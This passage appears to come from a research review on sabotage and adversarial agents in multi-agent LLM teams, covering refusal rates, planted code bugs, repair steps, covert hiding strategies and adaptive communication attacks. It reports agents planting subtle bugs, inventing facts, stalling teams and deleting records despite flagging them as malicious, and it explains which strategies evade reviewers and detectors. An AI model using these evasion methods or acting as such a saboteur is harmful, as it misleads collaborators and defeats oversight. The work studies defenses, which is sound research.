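where D is the sum of the ratings, D_m is the highest single rating, and T is the number of times the character speaks. T compensates for the extra chances to go wrong in a long dialogue. A character with two faults rated 4 and 2 over ten turns would score 5 − 3 − 0.4 + 1.5 = 3.1.

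The average score was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop is between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, so models have trouble playing even selfish characters who aren't cruel. Among the villains' traits, hypocrisy and deceit received the largest penalties. The pattern was nearly the same when Yi and colleagues changed the prompt from "you are" to "you are playing" the character. Letting models reason before answering didn't help.

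Yi and colleagues found that models replaced manipulation with plain aggression in many of the portrayals. In one example, two scheming rulers from a fantasy novel meet outside a tower, and each is supposed to manipulate the other. GLM-4.6, the highest-scoring model for villains, wrote a tense exchange of hints and provocations, while Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and physical threats. In a sabotage experiment, an openly aggressive saboteur would count as compliant because it behaves badly, but its teammates would spot it much more easily than a subtle one. The experiment would then overstate how well reviewers and detectors work.

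Yi and colleagues attribute the lower scores for villains to safety training, which teaches models to be honest and helpful. Their evidence is indirect. Claude models rank low as villains despite ranking near the top for general conversation, but the study doesn't compare one model before and after safety training. The 0.59-point gap between paragons and villains is also moderate. Each point of severity lowers the score by about half a point, so the gap amounts to roughly one extra point of severity per character. The rater is also a language model, and may have its own bias when judging villains.

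The more serious objection is that playing a villain and sabotaging work are different skills. Swapping two variables in a function takes programming knowledge but no feel for character. Alibaba's qwen3-max ranked last of 18 models at playing villains, but a different Qwen model did more damage than any other saboteur in McAllister and colleagues' test. This doesn't refute Yi and colleagues, since the two models are different versions and the tasks have little in common, but it is a good reason not to predict how well a model will sabotage work from how well it plays a villain in fiction.

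Their result is more relevant where the saboteur has to persuade its teammates. The adversaries in Nöther and colleagues' experiments had to do this and often succeeded, which suggests that models that play malicious roles poorly in fiction can still manipulate other agents effectively.

### Evidence that refusals are rare

The best counter-evidence comes from *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on agent teams. *TAMAS* tested ten models in teams of four agents, with tasks from education, law, finance, healthcare and news. In one of its six attacks, a "Byzantine agent" has malicious additions to its instructions and gives false or nonsensical answers, misuses its tools or adds noise. Each model faced 50 such cases in each team arrangement.

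Refusals were uncommon. In the three arrangements built with Microsoft's AutoGen software, most models never refused the Byzantine role, and the highest refusal rate was 8 percent, for GPT-4o-mini in one arrangement. In the two built with another framework, CrewAI, the highest was 16 percent, for Llama-3.1-8B. Refusals this rare would usually require only a small correction to the measured damage. Kavathekar and colleagues also saw agents recognize a request as harmful and carry it out anyway. One agent was told to delete all quiz records, flagged the instruction as potentially malicious, and then deleted them.

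These rates cover only open refusals. Kavathekar and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the runs, and a run counted as a refusal only if the agent gave ethical, legal or moral grounds and no other content. An agent that took some action but failed to cause harm went into the category "attempts the task, but then fails". That category could include agents that tried hard but whose teammates stopped them, as well as agents that barely tried. For GPT-4o-mini in one AutoGen arrangement, 4 percent of runs were refusals, 20 percent were successful attacks and 76 percent were failed attempts. If every success required compliance, the compliance rate was between 20 and 96 percent. GPT-4o also made sorting errors, and its F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false labels) against human labels was 80 percent for this attack.

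The framework also had a large effect on refusals. Kavathekar and colleagues tested direct prompt injection, in which a malicious command follows the user's ordinary request. When agents took turns in a fixed order, Llama-3.1-8B never refused in AutoGen but refused in 98 percent of cases in CrewAI. For GPT-4o, the figures were 8 and 78 percent. A refusal rate from one experiment therefore can't be used to fill in a missing rate in another, even if both use the same model.

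An agent that refuses an injected command has resisted a hijacking, which is a real protection in deployment, whereas refusing a role written by researchers only prevents them from adding a malicious agent to the team. It makes sense to leave refusals out when estimating how much damage a compromised agent does, but they should be counted in any estimate of how often an attacker succeeds.

Kavathekar and colleagues also tried an adversary that used only persuasion, and it failed with every model, in every domain and arrangement. They suggest that current agents may be fairly robust to persuasion. Another explanation, suggested by Yi and colleagues' results, is that the adversary may have been bad at manipulating. A record of what it wrote to its teammates would help decide between the two.

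Nöther and colleagues' results are ambiguous in the same way, though less so. The adversary runs on the same model as its teammates, and the main results give the attack's success rate but not how often the adversary tried. Refusals can't have been a major obstacle with Llama-70b, because its success rate was high, but Qwen3's rate ranged from 95 percent in travel planning to 13 percent in debate. Nöther and colleagues interpret the debate result as a sign that models trained to reason are harder to manipulate. It could also mean that a Qwen3 adversary is less willing or less able to mislead a debate. Their finding that more capable models are more vulnerable is also ambiguous, since a more capable model is also a more capable attacker.

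The models tested in TAMAS, such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Qwen3, are well behind those of late 2026. The Codex agent that refused to commit fraud was newer than any of them. Researchers who use current models can't assume that refusals will be as rare as they were in TAMAS.

### What a study should report

Researchers should at least publish the number of refusals for each model and each malicious prompt. They should count open refusals separately from runs in which the agent silently did honest work, because the two affect the score differently. They can estimate the loss from a missing contribution by running the team again with the agent's messages left blank. From that loss and the refusal rate, readers can work out how much of the drop in score came from sabotage.

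Measuring compliance requires examining the saboteur's output before teammates change it. For code, a researcher can compare the malicious draft with an honest draft from the same model and check whether the malicious one contains a bug that would produce a wrong answer. Test scores alone aren't enough, because missing code also fails the tests, and the tests may not cover the inputs that trigger a planted bug. When the saboteur and its teammates share a model, extra runs with the same saboteur model in every team would help show whether the damage comes from a strong attacker or weak defenders.

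In psychology, a manipulation check tests whether an experimental treatment changed what it was supposed to change. Here, the treatment is the malicious prompt, and the check has to cover the agent's aim as well as its output. Agent F's diary provided such a check, because it showed that the agent treated the distortions as legitimate standards. A study that claims to represent a knowingly malicious agent would need evidence that its saboteur didn't see itself as a tester or a guardian of quality. Researchers could also repeat the experiment with several cover stories. If the damage and the saboteur's replies to criticism stayed about the same under each, the choice of story would matter much less.

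A later study of saboteurs in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked already includes manipulation checks. Similar checks on short coding tasks would take little work, since McAllister and colleagues' malicious condition has 164 engineer replies for each model and set of prompts, few enough for one person to read.

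## The same sabotage test on ten models from two families

McAllister and colleagues ran their sabotage test on ten open-weight models (anyone can download the weights), so their results show how much the damage depends on the choice of model. Five are versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, and five are versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 0.27 to 27 billion. The team of agents, the 164 HumanEval problems and the saboteur's profile stayed the same. In each run, every agent ran on the same model.

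They also ran every test with a repair step at the end of the line. In this version, the quality-assurance engineer reviews the code and reports whether it found issues. If it did, a new agent called the Fixer reads the code and the report and writes the final version. Otherwise, the engineer's code is final. Work still passes only one way, and no agent can run the code.

### Drops with and without repair

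The table shows results for the models with at least 9 billion parameters. Scores are percentages of problems solved, and a negative drop means the team did better with the saboteur than without it.

| Model | Prompts | Control, no repair | Malicious, no repair | Drop, no repair | Drop with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | Simplified | 84.1 | 56.7 | 27.4 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 27B | Simplified | 84.1 | 60.4 | 23.8 | 2.4 |
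| Qwen 9B | Simplified | 91.5 | 70.7 | 20.7 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 27B | Simplified | 97.6 | 43.9 | 53.7 | 0.6 |
| Gemma 12B | Original | 73.2 | 54.9 | 18.3 | −1.2 |
| Gemma 27B | Original | 85.4 | 67.7 | 17.7 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 9B | Original | 93.9 | 72.6 | 21.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | Original | 97.6 | 58.5 | 39.0 | −1.2 |

The smallest models did no measurable damage. Gemma 0.27B solved 15 problems whichever profile its engineer had, because it failed nearly all the problems anyway. McAllister and colleagues attribute the larger drops in bigger models to their greater ability to carry out any instruction, good or bad.

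But coding skill alone doesn't predict the damage. With the simplified prompts, Qwen 4B, Gemma 12B and Gemma 27B each solved 138 problems in the control run, but their scores fell by 2.4, 27.4 and 23.8 points under sabotage. Qwen 4B may have planted fewer bugs, or bugs that the tests didn't catch; the scores don't distinguish between the two.

### How the paired test works

Each model attempts the same 164 problems with an honest engineer and with a malicious one, so every problem gives a pair of results. McNemar's test uses only the problems where the two results differ. These are the b problems that the team solved only with the honest engineer and the c problems that it solved only with the malicious one. If the malicious profile made no difference, each of these b + c problems would be equally likely to belong to either group. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of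 a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

For Gemma 27B with repair, b was 6 and c was 2. The chance of two or fewer heads in eight tosses is 37/256, or about 0.145. Doubling it to include equally uneven splits the other way gives p = 0.289, so chance could easily produce this result. Without repair, b was 42 and c was 3, and p was below one in a hundred million. For Qwen 27B without repair, the split was 88 to 0.

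When researchers run ten tests at once, one may look significant by chance. McAllister and colleagues therefore apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction, under which the smallest of ten p-values must be below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. In the table, all the drops without repair are significant after this correction, and none of the drops with repair are.

The repair step may still have left some damage. A p-value below 0.005 requires at least nine broken problems, even if the attack fixes none by accident. A net loss of eight problems, or 4.9 points, therefore can't be significant, and Gemma 12B lost exactly that many after repair (b = 11, c = 3, p = 0.057). The evidence for full recovery is much stronger for Qwen, where the attack broke only one problem at each of the two larger sizes.

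### What a study of one family would have found

The drop caused by sabotage grew with model size in Qwen but leveled off after 12 billion parameters in Gemma. With the simplified prompts, Qwen's drop went from 0 at the smallest size to 20.7 points at 9 billion parameters and 53.7 at 27 billion. The original prompts give the same contrast between the families. Testing only Qwen would therefore have suggested that sabotage gets worse as models grow, with no sign of a limit.

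In teams with no repair step, moving from Gemma 12B to 27B raised the score under sabotage from 56.7 to 60.4, while moving from Qwen 9B to 27B lowered it from 70.7 to 43.9. Two researchers who each tested one family would therefore have given opposite advice about upgrading. Two families are too few to show which pattern is typical, and they differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

The repair step helped in both model families and with both sets of prompts, so this finding is much safer to generalize than the 53.7-point drop, which comes from one model with one set of prompts.

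### Does repair rescue linear teams?

Huang and colleagues ranked linear teams as the least resilient and recommended hierarchical ones. McAllister and colleagues' repaired teams are still linear but lose very little, which suggests that the earlier linear teams were fragile because no agent corrected the work. Huang and colleagues' own Inspector had already restored most of a linear team's score. McAllister and colleagues didn't test flat or hierarchical teams, so the ranking may still hold, but the two results together weaken the claim that linear teams are inherently fragile.

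One example from Qwen 27B shows how the repair worked. The task was to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The malicious engineer sorted the list and compared neighbors, but stopped one pair too early and added a comment to justify the stopping point. The quality-assurance engineer found a list on which the code gave the wrong answer, and the Fixer corrected the loop. The three agents before the malicious engineer had all specified the correct stopping point, which made the error easier to catch. A malicious architect could have corrupted those instructions, and McAllister and colleagues list this among the cases they didn't test.

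With the simplified prompts, the attack survived repair in 19 cases among the four larger models. In seven of them, all on Gemma, the reviewer approved the bad code. One reviewer worked through an input on which the code fails and claimed that the code gave the right answer. Running the code would have exposed the mistake. In another eleven cases, the reviewer reported a problem but the Fixer's version still failed. In the remaining case, Qwen 27B's reviewer described the bug correctly, but its report contained the phrase that meant "no issues", so the program wrongly skipped the Fixer.

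Easy tasks probably also help the repair step. Qwen 27B solves 160 of the 164 problems with an honest engineer, so its Fixer could often write a fresh solution without understanding the sabotage. HumanEval dates from 2021, so models may have seen its solutions in training. Reviewing is harder for a weaker model. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, 2025) found that when GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether 492 pieces of AI-written code were correct, they were right only 68.5 and 63.9 percent of the time.

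In a linear team with a repair step, the Fixer works last and no other agent checks what it writes, so a malicious Fixer could probably do as much damage as a malicious engineer does in the team without repair.

### The two sets of prompts

McAllister and colleagues say that the two prompt styles converge to within a few points at larger sizes, which holds for Qwen 27B's control runs but not for its runs with a malicious engineer. In the control runs, the team of agents solved 160 problems with either style. With a malicious engineer, it solved 72 with the simplified prompts, a drop of 53.7 points, and 96 with the original ones, a drop of 39.0 points.

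The forced opening "Here is the code:", which only the simplified prompts use, may explain part of this gap, though McAllister and colleagues didn't test it separately. Without it, the engineer might have reasoned its way to an honest solution before writing any code. The original prompts also leave more room to refuse, but open refusals can't explain the smaller drop, because they count as failed problems and would have made it larger. The engineer must instead have written more correct code with the original prompts, or more bugs that the tests missed.

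Other differences between the prompts could also explain the result. The simplified prompts changed the other agents' instructions too. The original-style prompts told the saboteur to follow its profile, while the simplified ones kept the ordinary goal of implementing the function, which should have made the original-style saboteur more obedient. Qwen 9B also lost about the same amount with both styles. Running the original prompts with the forced opening and the simplified ones without it would show how much the opening matters.

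Prompt style had an even larger effect on some small models. Gemma 4B's control score was 62.8 with the simplified prompts and 30.5 with the original ones. With the original prompts, its engineer sometimes wrote a project plan but no code, and the malicious profile raised the score to 40.2. McAllister and colleagues suggest that the more detailed malicious instructions kept the model focused on coding.

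### When one model plays every role

The saboteur, its teammates and the reviewer all run on the same model in these tests. McAllister and colleagues point out that the Fixer is therefore exactly as capable as the saboteur. They describe a "compliance–correction symmetry", in which a model's ability to repair sabotage at least matches its ability to commit it. But they never mixed models within a team, so their results can't show what would happen if Qwen 27B sabotaged a team whose reviewer was Gemma 12B.

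Sharing a model is realistic for hijacking, because an outsider could take over one agent in a team that runs on a single model and leave the others honest. It is less realistic for misalignment that comes from training. Every agent on that model has had the same training, so the reviewer might be misaligned too. A test with one prompted saboteur and an honest reviewer excludes that possibility.

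Sabotage could be harder to catch when the saboteur and the reviewer run on the same model, because a model that overlooks a certain mistake when writing code may also overlook it when reviewing code. A saboteur told to make its bugs look like honest mistakes would choose ones that look plausible to it, and those would probably look plausible to the reviewer too.

Shared habits could also make sabotage easier to catch. If the reviewer would have written the same solution as an honest engineer, a changed line stands out. The reviewer may also look first for the kinds of bug the saboteur thought of first. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) uses a similar regularity as a defense. Its method selects the answer closest in meaning to a large enough group of the others, on the assumption that honest answers resemble each other more than they resemble malicious ones.

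### Evidence on shared mistakes

Different models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, the average was 60 percent, while choosing at random among the wrong answers would give 33 percent. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent at random.

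Choosing models from different developers reduces this overlap only a little. On the HuggingFace data, after adjusting for accuracy and other features, agreement was 6.6 points higher between models from the same developer and 7.6 points higher between models with the same architecture. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when their developers and architectures differed. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own family, because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given.

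These are unintentional errors on multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how often a reviewer would miss a planted bug. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, comes closer to measuring that. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts and then planted five errors in each. GPT-5.4, two Gemini models and new sessions of Opus 4.6 reviewed them.

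For each pair of reviews, Song took the errors that at least one review found and measured the share that both found. This overlap was 52 to 62 percent when the same model wrote both reviews and 37 to 46 percent when different models did, so switching models changed which errors the reviews found. One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7 percent of the errors, while two Claude reviews found 42.7 percent. But two GPT-5.4 reviews found almost as many as the mixed pair, so the gain may come mostly from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer.

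On code, Claude's reviews of its own work had the best F1 score, 40.7 against 37.2 for GPT-5.4. The advantage came from fewer false alarms. Claude found slightly fewer of the planted errors (36.7 percent against 40.0), so its higher score doesn't show that shared habits help a reviewer find errors. Song's data are also weak, because the Claude reviews survive only as transcribed records and nobody checked by hand whether the software matched findings to errors correctly.

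The reviewer's strength seems to matter at least as much as whether it is a different model from the one that wrote the code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reviewed each other's solutions, and their own, to 116 programming problems that were newer than either model's training data.

| Writer | Reviewer | Solved before review | Fixed by review | Broken by review | Solved after review |
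|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 | 6 | 98 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 26 | 5 | 104 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 | 3 | 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 | 13 | 96 |

GPT-5.5 fixed many of its own mistakes, so a reviewer can catch mistakes made by its own model. Using a different model as the reviewer helped only when that model was also the stronger coder. These mistakes were all unintentional, though, and a saboteur might choose bugs that its own model is unusually bad at finding.

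### Mixed-model teams with a malicious member

In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) tested mixed teams with a prompted adversary. Three agents answer a math or science question, then revise their answers over several rounds after reading each other's. The adversary's prompt gives it a plausible wrong answer to argue for. The flip rate is the share of questions, among those that every honest agent answered correctly at first, on which at least one honest agent ended up wrong.

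| Team's main model and test | No adversary | Adversary, all one model | Adversary, one honest agent replaced by gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard math | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, hard math | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

Replacing one honest agent with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, lowered the flip rate in all three settings. Nilayam and colleagues conclude that mixing models can be a defense. But gpt-oss is one of the two honest agents included in the mixed team's flip rate, so part of the drop may just reflect that gpt-oss is hard to mislead.

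The gpt-oss agent may also just be better at math. When Nilayam and colleagues added an honest gpt-oss agent to a Llama team with no adversary, the honest agents' final accuracy rose from 42 to 71 percent. A replacement from another family that was no stronger than Llama would better test whether the difference between models matters.

Experiments without an adversary suggest that the strength of a team's models matters more than their variety. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 230 mixed teams and found that accuracy rose with the strength of the members, with no benefit from including more model families. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), most mixed teams scored between the worst and best single-model teams. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and its mixed teams did worse than the best single-model team in six of eight comparisons. Replacing a strong agent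 with a weaker one for the sake of variety could easily make a team worse.

The added model could also be the adversary. When gpt-oss played that role in the Llama team, the honest agents' final accuracy fell to 22 percent. Nilayam and colleagues calculate how likely the added model would have to be to turn adversarial before adding it did more harm than good. The result depends heavily on the measure. Using the share of answer changes that were harmful, their formula gives about 98 percent. Applying the same formula to final accuracy, with a gain of 29 points and a loss of 20, gives 59 percent, which is still high.

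### Short tasks and small models

McAllister and colleagues expect subtle bugs to be harder to repair in a large code repository than in HumanEval's short functions. A Fixer can rewrite a ten-line function from scratch, but not a whole repository. They also note that their attacker is static, so it can't tailor its bugs to the Fixer.

McAllister and colleagues call behavior above 100 billion parameters the most pressing open question, since none of their models exceeds 27 billion. *Agent Q-Mix* (2026) offers a little evidence from gpt-oss-120b. When one of three agents deliberately answered multiple-choice questions wrong, accuracy fell by 2.9 points with the paper's own method for choosing which agents communicate, and by 8.6 to 10 points with three older methods. The published figures fit a test of 70 questions, so the drops would be only two to seven questions. The experiment also tested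 only one model size and no coding task. The damage rose steeply for Qwen and fell slightly for Gemma between the two largest sizes that McAllister and colleagues tested, so their results give little basis for predicting what a much larger model would do.

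## Saboteurs told how to hide, and attackers that adapt

The malicious engineer in McAllister and colleagues' test has no plan for dealing with teammates and no chance to change its approach. In other experiments, researchers tell the saboteur how to hide, for example by arguing for an inferior answer on the grounds that it seems safer. An adaptive adversary changes its behavior in response to the team's defenses. A team that copes well with crude errors could still do badly against a saboteur with a good strategy, and worse against one that learns from its failures.

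### Four hiding strategies in three kinds of team

In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wrote instructions for four kinds of covert saboteur. With "suboptimal fixation", the saboteur keeps recommending a defensible but inferior answer. With "reframing misalignment", it steers the team toward a slightly different problem. With "fake injection", it presents invented facts as common knowledge, and with "execution delay", it wastes the team's time by raising needless concerns.

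The researchers put one saboteur at a random position in each team and ran every agent on GPT-4o-mini. In decentralized teams, the agents discuss the problem as equals and vote. In centralized teams, a coordinator hands out the work and collects the results. In layered teams, an analyst at the top divides the task, solvers do the parts, and a validator at the bottom combines and checks the solvers' work. Each team attempted 100 questions from each of six sets, which covered general knowledge, math, biographies and coding (HumanEval).

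The table shows the performance drop in points, averaged over the six sets, and how well a detector identified each kind of saboteur.

| Strategy | Decentralized | Centralized | Layered | Detector's F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal fixation | 8.7 | 9.0 | 8.7 | 78–81 |
| Reframing misalignment | 11.7 | 7.2 | 11.3 | 72–74 |
| Fake injection | 18.8 | 9.3 | 12.2 | 71–73 |
| Execution delay | 1.3 | −0.3 (a gain) | 1.2 | 65–70 |

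How well each team structure resists sabotage depends on the saboteur's strategy. Decentralized teams lost about twice as much as centralized ones when the saboteur invented facts, but all three structures lost about the same when it argued for inferior answers. In Xie and colleagues' results, reframing cut layered teams' accuracy on school math problems from 94 to 69. This doesn't support their description of layered teams as highly robust, or their statement that accuracy on these problems stayed high under every strategy.

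Execution delay barely changed the scores, so a measure of resilience based on scores alone would miss it. But it increased text token use by 56 percent in decentralized teams, 49 percent in layered ones and 25 percent in centralized ones.

The detector, AgentXposed, estimates each agent's personality traits from its messages, watches for changes, and asks follow-up questions. It did much better against two saboteurs that made no effort to hide than against those that hid. One confidently stated made-up facts, and the other had a manipulative personality written into its prompt. In centralized teams, the detector's F1 score was above 89 for both. In decentralized teams, it missed 44 percent of the saboteurs that used execution delay. A detector that looks reliable in tests with crude saboteurs may miss many that hide.

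Xie and colleagues conclude that more disruptive strategies are easier to detect. This fits their detection tests, but those used only one set of general-knowledge questions, on which suboptimal fixation did the most damage and was the easiest to detect. In coding, suboptimal fixation lowered scores by only 4 to 10 points, while reframing lowered them by 14 to 33. If detection works about as well in coding as in general knowledge, reframing would be harder to detect there than suboptimal fixation, despite doing more damage.

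They also tried two responses to a suspected saboteur, again with suboptimal fixation. Removing the agent recovered around 10 points in several of the knowledge and arithmetic tests, but lowered coding scores in all three structures, perhaps because the team lost a worker. Reminding the agent of its proper role and task raised coding scores by 2 to 4 points. A reminder seems less likely to work on an agent whose harmful aim comes from training.

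In another test, decentralized teams with a reframing saboteur solved 56 percent of the coding problems when they had three agents and 31 percent when they had six. Xie and colleagues interpret this to mean that larger teams are more vulnerable. The test included no teams without a saboteur, though, so some of the decline could come from the difficulty of coordinating six agents.

### An advisor left to choose its own strategy

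When researchers give a saboteur its strategy, the attack can only be as good as the strategy they thought of. *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* (Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues, 2026) compares advisors that were given a strategy with one that had to find its own. A leader agent calculates the pressure loss in a water pipe. The correct answer is 0.32 pascals, but in the standard version the advisor insists on a wrong friction formula that gives 0.125 pascals. Both agents run on GPT-4o mini, and the leader's instructions warn it about misleading advice. The agents talk for up to five rounds, and the researchers repeated each version 30 times.

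The results below come from Wiesmeier and colleagues' supplement. The last column counts correct answers among all 30 conversations, including those that ended without a decision.

| Advisor's instructions | Leader accepted the wrong answer | Leader rejected it | No decision | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard wrong formula | 43% | 47% | 10% | 12 |
| Same formula, most successful supplied argument | 63% | 23% | 13% | 6 |
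| Same formula, react flexibly to the team | 23% | 50% | 27% | 13 |
| Choose its own way to mislead | 13% | 20% | 67% | 6 |

The advisor that chose its own approach got the team to accept few errors, but it left the team with as few correct answers as the most successful supplied argument did, because most of its conversations never reached a decision. A wrong answer is worse in practice than no answer, since a user would notice that the team hadn't answered but might build a pipe system around a wrong number.

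This advisor's instructions are also somewhat uncertain. The supplement prints the same prompt for it and for another advisor that was meant to propose several wrong solutions. One of the two prompts is probably a misprint, because only 27 percent of conversations with the other advisor ended without a decision, and the difference between the two advisors would be surprising if both had received the same prompt.

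Telling the advisor to react flexibly is the closest the experiment comes to an adaptive adversary. This instruction made the conversations longer but didn't mislead the leader more often. The acceptance rate fell from 43 to 23 percent, although with 30 conversations per version the drop could be chance. GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, so the result is weak evidence about what current models could do with the same instruction.

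A stronger advisor wasn't more persuasive either. When GPT-4o played the advisor, the leader accepted the wrong formula in only 13 percent of conversations. GPT-4o may have been less willing to push a false claim, or may have argued for it badly, much as models do when they play fictional villains, but the acceptance rates alone don't show which.

The leader accepted subtle errors much more often than crude ones. In a problem about a loaded beam, it accepted formulas for the wrong shape of beam in 3 and 7 percent of conversations. When the advisor used the right shape but swapped its height and width, the leader accepted the formula in 53 percent of conversations, or 39 percent if the problem stated the direction of the load.

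The order of speaking also mattered. The leader accepted the wrong answer in 30 percent of conversations when a misleading advisor spoke before an honest one, and in none when the honest advisor spoke first. An attacker that could choose when to speak would therefore have an advantage that a test with a fixed order doesn't measure.

Leaders running on GPT-4o or o3-mini never accepted the wrong formula, which Wiesmeier and colleagues treat as evidence that stronger models are much more robust. But their advisor stuck to one fixed claim, which a model can dismiss if it knows the right formula. The warning also made a large difference. Without it, the standard leader accepted the wrong answer in all 30 conversations.

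### A saboteur that criticism cannot change

*Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) tested saboteurs in a version of the cooking game Overcooked, where four agents have 180 seconds to make and serve as many soups as they can. Each agent has its own job, and they coordinate by chat. The main experiment had 720 episodes, with OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini in every role. It covered three kitchen layouts, three kinds of saboteur plus a team without one, and two levels of suspicion among the honest agents.

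The "Reneger" promises to do one task and then does another. The "Misallocator" takes over its teammates' jobs. The "Disruptor" leaves ingredients in inconvenient places, which slows down everyone who needs them later. Heo and colleagues adjusted the hidden instructions so that each saboteur would misbehave about 30 percent of the time. In the game logs, the actual rates were 30 to 32 percent, compared with a 6.5 percent rate of similar slips in honest teams. This is much better control than Huang and colleagues had over their GPT-3.5 saboteurs.

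The following results are for teams at the lower level of suspicion. Honest teams averaged 7.4 soups.

| Saboteur | Soups served | Action at which a teammate first noticed a problem | Episodes in which teammates named the saboteur | Episodes in which one message named it and described the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reneger | 6.0 | 47th | 90% | 61% |
| Misallocator | 6.3 | 42nd | 88% | 54% |
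| Disruptor | 4.7 | 77th | 97% | 31% |

Teammates named the Disruptor most often, yet it did the most damage and the teams hardly recovered from it. Heo and colleagues argue that naming a saboteur isn't enough, and that a team recovers when the same message also describes what is wrong, as in "Player 2, the right pot only has tomatoes". The others can then see how to reorganize the work.

The evidence for this comes mostly from comparing three kinds of sabotage, and the Reneger's damage may just be easier to repair, regardless of what anyone writes. Within each kind, the difference is small. Teams that named the Disruptor averaged 4.7 soups, while those that also described the problem in the same message averaged 5.0. For the Reneger, the figures were 5.9 and 6.4.

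The saboteur's design matters even more for interpreting these results. Each agent has one part that chooses its actions and another that writes its chat messages. Heo and colleagues fixed the saboteur's harmful policy in the part that chooses actions, so the saboteur could reply to complaints, but they could not change what it did. In 64 of the 90 Disruptor episodes, teammates repeated a request at least once without adding new information, though no such request could have worked. Teams could recover only by working around the saboteur. In 48 percent of the corrective messages about the Reneger, the speaker changed its own plans instead of giving the Reneger an order.

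If a saboteur responded to criticism, its teammates might be able to stop it just by naming it. It might also behave well until they stopped watching, or switch from the Disruptor's methods to the Misallocator's, which would make the team's workarounds less useful. The experiment shows how a team copes with an agent that behaves badly at a steady rate, so the gap between detection and recovery could be larger or smaller with one that adapts.

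### The cost of suspicion

In half of the episodes, Heo and colleagues told the honest agents to work out who was causing any problem and confront that agent. In teams without a saboteur, this instruction reduced the average number of soups from 8.0 to 5.0. The agents treated ordinary delays as someone's fault, and each accusation interrupted both the accuser and the accused.

The same instruction raised the average from 2.7 to 4.8 soups with a Disruptor and from 5.0 to 6.5 with a Misallocator, and made no clear difference with a Reneger. These gains are doubtful, because an appendix gives averages of 4.7 and 6.3 soups for the same two saboteurs under the weaker instruction, which would reduce the gains to 0.1 and 0.2 soups. The loss in honest teams is better supported, since it would still be about 32 percent with the appendix's baseline of 7.4.

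Even if the larger gains are right, strong suspicion pays off only when saboteurs are common. Suppose the only possible saboteur is a Disruptor, which a team contains with probability p. Suspicion then gains 2.1 soups with probability p and loses 3.0 with probability 1 − p, so it helps on average only if

2.1 × p > 3.0 × (1 − p)

which requires p to be above about 59 percent. No sensible deployer would run a team with odds like that.

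Huang and colleagues' warnings about a malicious teammate did very little harm to honest teams, so suspicion isn't always this harmful. Their agents had no time limit, whereas agents in the kitchen lose cooking time when they argue. Wiesmeier and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem. When a warned leader had only honest advisors, it kept looking for a misleading one, and more of its conversations ended without a decision.

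Heo and colleagues repeated the lower-suspicion episodes with two other sizes of GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen 3.5 model. The Disruptor took the longest to detect and did the most damage with every model. Each team lost between 2.5 and 2.7 soups to it, so results varied much less between models than in McAllister and colleagues' test. Holding the rate of sabotage steady may remove much of the variation, although the published check of that rate covers only gpt-5.4-mini.

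### Attackers that learn from failure

Experiments with adaptive adversaries in teams are much rarer, and the main ones don't put an adaptive saboteur inside the team during the test. In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the attacker runs on GPT-4o and controls the messages sent to one honest agent. Before each new message, it assesses how far its earlier messages advanced its goal and revises its approach. It has information about the team's task but not about the team's structure or models.

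The attacker tried either to make the team's answer contain a specific harmful change or to make the team refuse to answer. Its success rate ranged from 41 to 99 percent across 64 combinations of goal, task, software framework and team structure. To allow comparison with the earlier rankings of team structures, the table averages the results for harmful changes over both frameworks and both question sets of each type.

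| Task | Chain | Tree | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 85% | 47% | 59% |
| Coding | 97% | 92% | 95% |

On multiple-choice questions, the chain was again the weakest structure. In coding, the structures barely differed because the attack nearly always worked. He and colleagues suggest that teammates accepted the harmful code more readily because it left the solution to the original problem intact. A structure that helps a team notice wrong answers may therefore offer little protection against attacks that don't change the answer.

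The success rates are high, but they don't show how much the attacker gained from learning. The attacker revised its approach in all of these runs, so there are no runs without revision to compare them with. A fixed message might have worked nearly as well in the easiest cases.

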